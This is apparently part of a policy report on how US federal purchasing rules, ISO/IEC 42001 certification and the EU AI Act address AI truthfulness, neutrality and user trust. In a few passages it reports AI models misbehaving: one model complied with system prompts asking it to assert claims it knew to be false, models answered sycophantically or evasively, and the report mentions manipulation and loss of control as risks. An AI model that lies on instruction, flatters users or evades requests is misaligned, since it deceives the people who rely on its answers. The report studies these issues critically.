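To meet the requirement of ideological neutrality, models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". Developers must also not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A slant picked up accidentally from training data would not break the rule for developers. A deliberate slant might not break it either if the vendor disclosed it, for example by publishing the system prompt (the standing instructions a company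 gives a model before a conversation starts).

The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma, and describes DEI as including the "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model can hardly summarise research on unconscious bias without discussing the concept, and the order does not explain how incorporating a concept differs from discussing it accurately. Vought's memo omits DEI from the principle, so the rule looks more even-handed, but it is no more precise.

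### What a vendor must supply

An agency buying a language model must request at least four things from the vendor:

- An acceptable use policy, usually written by the model's developer, sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses.
- A model, system or data card summarises matters such as training, known risks and benchmark scores.
- Resources for end users, such as tutorials, help customers use the model properly.
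- A feedback mechanism lets users report outputs that violate the principles. A general email inbox is enough.

An agency can ask for more documentation if its planned use calls for it, and Vought suggests that public-facing models may need it. This documentation can include system prompts, content filters, training done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign regulations, and bias test methods and results. Agencies can also ask for features that make a model cite its sources, which could help users directly. In the experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when replies included sources.

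Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. He recognises that a reseller may know much less about a model than its developer. The rules exempt models that agencies get under free open-source licences. They also exempt national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules there too.

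Despite its title, the memo does not require anyone to measure public trust. Agencies must give end users, who are often federal employees, a way to report bad outputs. The memo provides no remedy for a member of the public who acts on a wrong answer from an agency's chatbot.

### Contracts and remedies

Vought tells agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the executive order, the agency must first give the vendor a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the vendor does not fix it and the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model.

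Agencies have turned these instructions into quite different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause that took effect in May. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, published drafts of its own clause in March and June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The final version took effect on October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), GSA removed a ban on embedding partisan judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles".

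| | M-26-04 | Energy Department clause | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | The model is truthful and acknowledges uncertainty | The contractor uses reasonable processes to promote factual output | The contractor makes reasonable efforts to have the model answer factually; the model must acknowledge uncertainty |
| Neutrality | No manipulation for dogmas and no hidden, intentional judgments | No systematic favouring of a party, ideology or viewpoint by default | No ban on partisan judgments, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
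| Testing | Agencies may request the vendor's results | The contractor tests for bias and rechecks compliance every year | The government may run automated tests |
| Remedies | Termination if the vendor refuses to correct a violation | Time to correct, then withheld payment, suspension, a bad performance record or termination | Suspension at any time; removal costs capped at 25% of the order |

The Energy Department's neutrality rule is stricter than the memo's because it does not depend on the developer's intent. Its clause also does the most to help users calibrate their trust. The contractor must document the subjects on which the model is less reliable, warn end users about them, and not configure the system in a way that hides the limits of its reliability. The department also requires AI systems to comply with NIST's risk management guidance, which is otherwise voluntary. The department's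 rules do not yet cover its management and operating contracts.

The GSA clause overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors must also report within seven days any material change that makes the model substantially more biased or less truthful. An agency that uses GSA's softer wording may have to add terms on neutrality, because M-26-04 still requires contracts to address it as well as truthfulness.

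### Testing for truth

To test truth-seeking, an agency needs questions with known answers, and some that nobody can answer, to see whether the model admits that it doesn't know. The agency must also decide how to weigh a wrong answer against a refusal to guess, since M-26-04 does not set a weighting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions it had to answer from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. An agency that counted only right answers would prefer Mythos 5.1, while one more worried about false statements might prefer Mythos 5.

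Anthropic also found that, when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it was more likely than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts asking it to assert claims it knew to be false. A model that is truthful in its developer's tests could therefore become less truthful when a reseller gives it different instructions. M-26-04 makes disclosure of resellers' changes optional, though these changes seem important enough to belong on the minimum list.

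### Testing for neutrality

AI companies usually test neutrality by comparing a model's replies to opposing requests. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics. Each pair requested the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as essays defending Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models, graded whether the two replies showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

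| Model | Even-handedness, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic gave its own models a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. It acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results. The scores therefore apply to a model together with its instructions, so an agency that builds its own chatbot on Claude may not get the same behaviour.

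The scores also depend on the grader. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the answers, it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement for human graders in a similar exercise. The results differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether such evasion counts as bias.

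OpenAI also tests its models for political bias and found less in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99% for even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no details of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them. The site ran its own test on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a grader from outside Anthropic judged them even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. The result is consistent with Anthropic's figure, but the test was too small to confirm it, since a model with a true rate of about 90% could plausibly pass all 36.

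The grader compares a model's replies with each other, not with the facts, so a score near 100% does not show that the model is truthful. If the evidence on a question strongly favours one side, an honest model may lose marks for presenting a weaker case for the other. A model that invented studies to strengthen that case could score better. An agency would therefore need to test for truth and neutrality separately, and decide which matters more when they conflict.

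### Neutrality as users see it

Another approach is to ask the public, as the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did in 2025 when they had a large US sample rate the political slant of model answers. Such ratings measure perceived neutrality. M-26-04 does not require anyone to study this, but public trust presumably depends on it.

Perceived neutrality can differ from measured neutrality because a grader sees both replies in a pair, while a user sees only one and compares it with what she already believes. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both ask whether a claim by a Republican candidate is true, and the model correctly tells both that it is false. The model has treated them identically, but the Republican may well see a slant. A Democrat could react the same way when told that a claim from her own party is false.

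A model can also seem neutral without informing anyone well. If it argues eagerly for whichever side the user takes, it could score close to 100% on even-handedness, and users on both sides might find it fair because neither sees the other's conversations. Anthropic separately measures the share of replies that acknowledge opposing views, which would help to catch this. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest share of the six models, at 46%. Grok 4 had 34% and Llama 4 had 31%, although their even-handedness scores were 30 points apart.

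An agency that judged neutrality only by public ratings might therefore choose a sycophantic model over an accurate one. Naveed and Fain's experiment also suggests this risk. Ratings would still be useful alongside a paired test, particularly if the agency checked whether the answers people called slanted were accurate.

### The dispute over the rules

The administration argues that building ideology into a model makes its output less accurate. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes the order as protecting Americans from output biased by DEI "at the cost of accuracy". The order cites one model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements, and a third that asserted that a user should not "misgender" someone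 even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate the private market, but it distinguishes such regulation from choosing what the government itself buys.

That distinction is reasonable, since any buyer may specify the product it wants, and a picture of a historical figure with the wrong race or sex is inaccurate. But two of the three examples concern images, while the binding rules cover language models. For image generators, agencies need only use the memo to guide their documentation requests where practicable.

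Vendors have objected mostly that the requirements are vague and cover things they cannot control. In comments on GSA's June draft, the app developers' association ACT (2026) wanted assurance that the principles would not apply to ordinary, good-faith decisions about training data, and the software industry group BSA called GSA's implementation of the principles infeasible. CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, pointed out that most contractors build on or use other companies' models and cannot guarantee that those are neutral. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft (Will, 2026). GSA's final wording addresses some of these complaints, because a company can show reasonable efforts more easily than it can prove that a model is neutral.

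Others object to the political pressure. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, called neutrality in AI models "unworkable" in remarks published in The American Bazaar, and said companies just change their speech to suit the politics of the moment. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* presents Anthropic's neutrality training as an example. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic reports it has trained models on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024, well before the order, but it added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt after it. Pressure on vendors is not necessarily bad if it makes a slanted model fairer. The greater danger is that "ideological dogmas" has no fixed meaning, so each administration can decide which views the term covers.

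Hickok (2026) argues that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies need to modify existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". GSA has the right to run its own tests, which partly addresses the concern about self-evaluation, but the government still has to decide what counts as passing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the Pentagon to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" and make them a primary criterion for purchases. A critic quoted in R Street's *Tech leader* accepts that military AI must be factually accurate, but asks what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

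## ISO/IEC 42001 and the international standards on AI trustworthiness

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary standard for the company behind a language model, whereas the US purchasing rules concern how the model answers questions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two non-governmental bodies based in Geneva, publish the standard.

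### Whose expectations count

ISO and IEC define trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, their joint committee on information technology, an advisory group arrived at this wording by collecting contributions and looking for common elements. The definition appears in the committee's 2020 report on trustworthy AI, according to arc42's *ISO/IEC TR 24028:2020*. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022) repeats the definition and gives 15 example characteristics, including accuracy, safety and transparency, which overlap with NIST's seven. Which characteristics apply depends on the context, and they can describe an organisation as well as a product.

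A system can meet people's expectations without deserving their reliance. A chatbot that is often wrong still does what a bank's customers expect if the bank has told them it is often wrong. Ann, who accepts every answer, expects the chatbot always to be right, which no chatbot can be. Some people may also expect a chatbot to agree with them, and a sycophantic one might satisfy them better than an honest one.

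Stakeholders also want different things, and the definition does not rank their wishes. The bank may want fewer phone calls, while the customer wants to know the right fee. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the published text of 42001, uses the term "interested party" broadly enough to include anyone who feels affected by a decision. But the company determines which parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements its management system will address. The system will address a customer's wish for correct answers if the company chooses to include it, or if a law or contract requires the company to do so.

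The word "verifiable" is more demanding, because it covers measurement and proof by objective evidence. A tester can check whether a chatbot quotes the right fee, but has no comparable way to check its marriage advice. An auditor with access to the company's files can also verify things a customer cannot.

The ISO/IEC report *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) surveys threats to trustworthiness and ways to reduce them, but its scope excludes setting levels of trustworthiness. It has a short section on how people interact with computers. The sections closest to user trust, on managing expectations, product labelling and cognitive science research, share a single page with the start of the conclusions.

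### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023. It has the same clause structure as their standards for managing quality and information security, so a company already certified to one of them can build on its existing procedures. The introduction mentions three features of AI that may need special management: automated decisions that are hard to explain, systems that learn from data, and systems that keep learning during use. None of these is specific to generative AI, though a chatbot may have all three.

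A company seeking certification goes through roughly these steps:

1. It sets a scope, which defines the activities and AI systems that the management system covers. A large company can certify one division, because "organisation" then means only the part inside the scope.
2. Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. The policy must commit the company to meeting applicable requirements and to improving the management system.
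3. The company sets criteria for which risks are acceptable and assesses its AI systems against them.
4. It carries out an impact assessment, a documented process for identifying and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies.
5. It chooses controls, meaning measures that maintain or change a risk, and compares them with a reference list in Annex A. A statement of applicability records the necessary controls and the reasons for including or excluding each one.
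6. It monitors the results, audits itself and reports to top management, which reviews the whole system. When something fails to meet a requirement, the company must deal with the cause.
7. A certification body audits the company in two stages, as the certifier DQS explains, and issues a certificate if the company conforms. Certificates last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year, according to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*.

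Everything after the third step depends on the company's own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to have these criteria but sets no maximum error rate for a chatbot. ISO and IEC also acknowledge, in a note to the definition of a control, that controls may not always have the intended effect.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, as Mohandas notes in a guide for the network Women in CyberSecurity. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), the final draft of the standard, divides the guidance on these controls into nine areas. The examples in the table are not from the standard.

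| Area | Controls | Example for a company that makes chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy every year |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, software and skills that the chatbot depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Consider what a wrong answer could cost a borrower |
| System life cycle | 9 | Set tests that each new version must pass |
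| Data | 5 | Record where the training data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Tell users what the chatbot is for |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Define how staff may use AI tools |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree who is responsible for which failures |

The four controls on information matter most to users. Under the first, the company works out what users need to know and provides it. The accompanying guidance suggests telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, when to override it and how accurate it is. The other three cover a way for outsiders to report harm, a plan for telling users about incidents, and a record of the company's duties to report to others.

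A company could apply the first control well by telling customers that its chatbot gets one in eight mortgage questions wrong. Or it could give only a general warning about possible mistakes and argue that users needed nothing more. If the company sells its chatbot to a bank, the "user" it informs may be the bank's staff, so accuracy figures might never reach the person asking about a mortgage.

The three controls on responsible use concern the company's own use of AI. Under them, the company sets out processes and objectives for responsible use and makes sure that it uses each system as intended. A bank could use these controls to make employees check AI-written letters before sending them, but none of the three requires the bank to find out whether customers over-rely on its chatbot and believe the chatbot's mistakes.

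An annex to the final draft lists 11 objectives that a company might adopt, including fairness, safety, robustness, and transparency and explainability. The list has no separate entry for accuracy or appropriate user trust. Companies may add these objectives, and those that sell chatbots probably should.

### The companion standards

Several other standards cover parts of the process. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments. A company could use such an assessment to examine whether people rely too much on a system's answers, since a false answer does more harm when people act on it. ISO/IEC 12792, also published in 2025, classifies the information that different groups may need about an AI system. It could help a vendor see that a bank's technical staff and its customers need different explanations, though complete documentation does not show that anyone understood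 it.

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) covers the quality of the AI system itself, so it is the closest of the group to a performance standard. It includes functional correctness, but sets no minimum level for it. It recognises that machine-learning systems usually do not give correct results in all circumstances, so developers need to measure how often they fail. For quality in use, it builds on an older software standard that counts trust as part of user satisfaction and defines it as confidence that the product will behave as intended. A user who trusts every chatbot would give any of them full marks, so a company could not use that score to judge whether the user's trust matches the system's reliability.

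ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), numbered 42006, applies to the auditors, adding AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Some well-known certificates are older than these requirements, including those announced by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in November 2024 and by Anthropic in January 2025. Accreditation bodies already supervised certifiers under the general standard, so these early audits were not necessarily poor, but the certifiers had no common rules on what an AI auditor needed to know.

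ISO and IEC have also worked on adding generative AI to ISO/IEC 22989, their standard for AI terminology. ISO/IEC 42001 takes its definitions specifically from the 2022 edition, so new terms would not automatically apply to it.

### A chatbot vendor seeks certification

Suppose a small software company sells banks a customer-service chatbot. The company built the chatbot on a large developer's model, which it can use over the internet but cannot inspect. One of the banks asks the company for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

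The vendor limits its scope to developing and supporting the chatbot. In its risk assessment, it identifies false answers about fees and loans as a serious risk and decides to tolerate a false-answer rate of up to 5%. It writes a test plan, collects documents from the model's developer, drafts a notice for users and opens an email address for complaints. In the statement of applicability, it leaves out some controls on training data because it does not train the model. After an internal audit and a management review, it invites a certification body.

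The auditor reads these documents, interviews staff and samples the records to see whether the company does what it wrote down.

| Subject | What the auditor examines | What can go unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | Whether the vendor has a test plan and a limit, and acts on the results | The true rate of false answers, and whether 5% is too many |
| The underlying model | How the vendor chooses and reviews its supplier | How the developer trained the model and how often it confabulates |
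| Information for users | Whether the vendor decided what users need and provided it | Whether customers read the notice or check answers because of it |
| Complaints | Whether the vendor records complaints and corrects the causes | Errors that no customer noticed |

Auditing is useful because a vendor that had never tested its chatbot, or had ignored a failed test, would have trouble passing an honest audit. The bank's own staff might never have asked to see the records.

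But the result is weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose the vendor tests 200 questions and finds 10 false answers, which is exactly 5%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 9%. If the bank's customers ask 20,000 questions a month, they would receive roughly 600 to 1,800 false answers. A careful auditor might criticise the sample, but 42001 sets no minimum size. A competitor that allowed only 1% of answers to be false would receive the same kind of certificate. Neither company would have to find out how many of the false answers customers believed.

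### What certificates cover

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) shows what such a vendor might receive. A-LIGN, a certification body, issued it to Automation Anywhere, a software company that combines its own models with models it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The scope covers all the AI-based automation software the company delivers to customers, including AI agents, and names the departments involved. The certificate is valid from October 21, 2025 to October 21, 2028.

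In the small print, A-LIGN states that the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified, and it bans the company from using the certification mark on its products. The certificate gives the version and date of the statement of applicability but doesn't list which controls the company left out. To find out, a reader would have to ask the company for that document. A-LIGN cites the general standard for certification bodies but does not mention 42006.

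Anthropic (2025) announced that Schellman, an accredited certification body, had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, and hoped this would further assure partners and the public of its commitment to safety. The announcement does not list the products in scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and a date but no scope either. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products and sends users of its consumer plans to a separate article. A person using the free version of Claude would need to find the certificate itself, which is available through Anthropic's online Trust Center, to learn whether it covers that version.

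Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists the products the certificate covers: Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for programs such as Word and Outlook, and Copilot Chat. Microsoft also warns business customers that they need their own assessor for their own controls, so a bank that uses Copilot is not covered by Microsoft's certificate.

Companies and reporters often blur the difference between certifying a management system and certifying a product. Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* correctly says that IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models, but it also quotes an IBM vice president who speaks of certification "for our flagship Granite models". TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* reports that the Granite 4.0 models themselves are certified. Google Cloud's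 *ISO/IEC 42001* describes the Gemini app as certified, although it adds that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". Someone who reads that an app is certified could easily conclude that an expert has checked its answers.

### Whether certificates improve calibration

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, published about six months before 42001, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels showing that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels increased people's trust and willingness to use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. The interviewees thought a label could ease worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about the model's performance were harder to address.

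A later experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, *In Seal We Trust?* (2024), found that seals generally made no difference to trust, but did increase it among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals to show that someone had verified the system, but they understood this kind of seal least. ISO is well known in business, so its standard might impress purchasing managers more than teenagers who use chatbots for homework. However, neither study tested ISO/IEC 42001.

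Both studies measured trust but did not count how many wrong answers people accepted, so they cannot show whether a label improves calibration. There is reason to doubt that it could, because a certificate stays the same whether an answer is right or wrong. It therefore can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, though it may help them choose between chatbots.

Ben, the more cautious user in the earlier example, shows when a certificate would be useful. He rejects 10% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Suppose seeing a certificate halves both rates. The table gives his average results for 100 answers.

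| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 80% right, no certificate | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| System 80% right, certificate | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| System 95% right, no certificate | 9.5 | 1 | 10.5 |
| System 95% right, certificate | 4.75 | 3 | 7.75 |

With the less reliable system, the certificate makes Ben's judgement worse. With the more reliable one, he misjudges fewer answers overall than he would without the certificate, but he still accepts three times as many wrong ones. The extra trust helps only if certified systems are reliable enough for the task, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish.

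Professional buyers can learn more from a certificate because they can ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and sometimes the audit report, which Microsoft provides for Copilot through a portal. If a bank found that the scope didn't cover its use of the product, or that the vendor had left out an important control, it would have a reason to trust the vendor less. Most end users see only the name of a standard, so the certificate mainly reassures them.

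### Objections and the case for process standards

ISO and IEC sell their standards and forbid anyone to post the text online without permission. Free previews contain definitions and tables of contents, but a customer who wants to know what a company had to do to get certified may have to buy the full document. The sales help fund the standards bodies' work, but charging for access is still open to serious objection when companies cite the standard to the public as a reason to trust them.

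Critics also worry that the companies write their own rules. Oracle says it helped develop 42001 and now holds a certificate, and Microsoft says it contributes to global standards on AI risk. Their involvement does not show that either company weakened the text. Engineers who build AI systems know a lot about how those systems fail, and national standards bodies vote on the result. But a large company can more easily afford years of committee meetings than a consumer group, which may help explain why the standard has so much on procedures and so little on what users experience.

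Certifiers also have a commercial incentive to overstate what certification means. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies companies, advertises the certificate as a source of competitive advantage in a brochure (BSI, 2025). Elsewhere, BSI cautions that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. That includes the EU's AI Act. European standards bodies adopted 42001 unchanged in March 2026, but this did not make it a harmonised standard, and a company does not show that its product meets the Act's requirements by setting its own risk criteria.

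The most important objection is that the certificate covers process, while users need to know about performance. Defenders reply that a product test would soon be out of date. Neowin reports that Microsoft's Copilot ran only on OpenAI's models when an auditor first certified its management system in March 2025, and that it also offered Anthropic's models by the 2026 audit. A certificate for one version of one model would have been of little use after that change. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*, the second audit again found no failures to meet the standard. CentrumXP adds that outside suppliers must pass Microsoft's security and privacy checks, and that business customers can switch those suppliers' models on or off without anyone having to rebuild the management system.

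Generative AI also makes a simple pass or fail harder to justify. In a review of earlier work, *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety engineering expects yes-or-no assurance, which does not suit systems that draw their outputs from a range of possibilities. Checking that a company keeps testing its system is a reasonable response.

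The defence is a reason for an auditor to examine the process, but not for customers to see only the certificate. An error rate suits a system whose answers vary, and a company can measure it again whenever the model changes. Help Net Security lists the areas of the Copilot audit as governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and supplier management. Accuracy is not among them, and auditors could find no problems even if a change of model had made the answers worse.

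The chatbot vendor could close much of this gap without a new standard. The auditor already looks at the vendor's limit for false answers and its latest test results, so the vendor could publish both with the certificate, broken down by subject. A customer might then learn that the chatbot is right 99% of the time about account fees but only 88% about mortgages, and phone the bank before signing a loan.

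## EU duties on general-purpose models and high-risk systems

Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's AI Act is binding, and it applies to any company that puts an AI system or model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". Its main trustworthiness duties apply to developers of general-purpose models and to those who provide or use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring.

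### From seven requirements to binding law

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The group held that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for making it ethical and robust. The preamble to the AI Act describes all seven as non-binding, but most have a counterpart among the Act's duties for high-risk systems, and some have one among its duties for general-purpose models.

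| Requirement of 2019 | Duty for high-risk systems | Duty for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can oversee and override the system (Article 14) | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity, for the most capable models only (Article 55) |
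| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training and test data (Article 10) | A public summary of training content (Article 53) |
| Transparency | Instructions for deployers (Article 13) | Documentation for authorities and downstream providers (Article 53) |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data (Article 10) | None of its own |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None; voluntary codes only | A record of energy use (Article 53) |
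| Accountability | Logs and a quality management system (Articles 12 and 17) | Incident reports, for the most capable models only (Article 55) |

Most AI products are neither general-purpose models nor high-risk systems. When the European Commission drafted the AI Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A chatbot that explains bank fees is not high-risk, so the high-risk duties don't apply to it. Its provider only has to tell people that they are talking to a machine and mark the chatbot's output as AI-generated. The Act's bans, including one on harmful manipulation, apply to every system.

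The expert group's 2020 self-assessment list included a question about whether companies had procedures to stop end users from relying too much on a system. The Act is narrower, mentioning overreliance explicitly only in Article 14, which protects the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### General-purpose models: who learns what

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than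 10²⁵ computing operations.

The two articles require different information for different readers. The AI Office in the table is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including test and evaluation results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| The model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that plan to build the model into their own systems |
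| A summary of the content used in training | The public |
| Serious incidents and corrective measures (systemic risk only) | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The training summary is the only item for the public. It is more useful to a novelist who suspects that a company copied her books than to a patient who wants to know how often the model gets drug doses wrong. Authorities must keep anything they obtain under these articles confidential.

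One argument for this arrangement is that end users deal with products, and a bank that adds its own instructions and documents to a model changes how often the answers are wrong. On this view, the model's developer should inform the bank, and the bank should inform its customers. But unless the bank's system is high-risk, the Act doesn't require it to pass on anything about accuracy. The bank could learn from the developer that the model is weak on mortgages and not tell its customers. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the value chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and examines the documents that pass between these key actors, who don't include end users.

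Developers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to prepare the first two items in the table. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. Experts can then test the model themselves, but developers do not have to publish test results.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, sets out specific steps for meeting these duties. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that signed in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

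The Code's transparency chapter includes a form showing whether each item of documentation is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The form has no column for end users. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information but does not require it.

Under the safety chapter, companies must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code describes manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It mentions persuasion that takes place over many turns of conversation and that people cannot reasonably detect. Manipulation is the risk most closely related to user trust, since a persuasive model can exploit the trust people have in it.

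Most misplaced trust involves no strategy, however. A chatbot that flatters its users or confidently states a wrong fee would probably not count as manipulation under the Code. But the Code lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the model properties that can contribute to systemic risk, and providers must also look for risks beyond the four it specifies. The provider makes the first assessment of whether a risk is systemic. It could reasonably decide that reliance by millions of people on bad medical advice qualifies, because the Act's definition covers harm to public health.

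Other parts of the Code, like ISO/IEC 42001, concern how a company is organised. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, under which a company assigns four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The company must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power.

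At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office explained how companies can analyse how a model is used as part of monitoring it after release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Developers could learn something about trust from this analysis, because usage records could show how often people open a cited source or question an answer. However, the Office presented usage analysis as a way of assessing systemic risks, and a company could do it without estimating how many wrong answers people accept.

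Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance. Downstream providers have a specific right to complain to the AI Office about a model's developer. End users can complain only to a national authority, where anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can file a complaint.

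### When a chatbot becomes high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or the safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity check, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and access to essential services. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

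Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the evaluation of job applicants as a high-risk use. The Act exempts some minor tasks, but never a system that profiles people, so a tool that ranks candidates is very unlikely to be exempt. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the hiring decision, even when a recruiter makes it (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*).

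General chatbots fit this scheme badly because companies sell them for almost any purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count a chatbot as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A ban in the terms of service would not be enough if the maker's examples or advertising promoted the banned use. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, calls this in effect a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and thinks it may set a high bar. The guidelines are not binding. The Commission's target for a final version is the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

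The classification also affects who has the provider's duties. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 200 applicants for a job. If the guidelines keep their draft wording, the outcomes would be roughly these:

| How the AI reached the employer | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's maker advertises it for screening applicants | The chatbot's maker |
| The maker offers it for any task and excludes nothing | The chatbot's maker |
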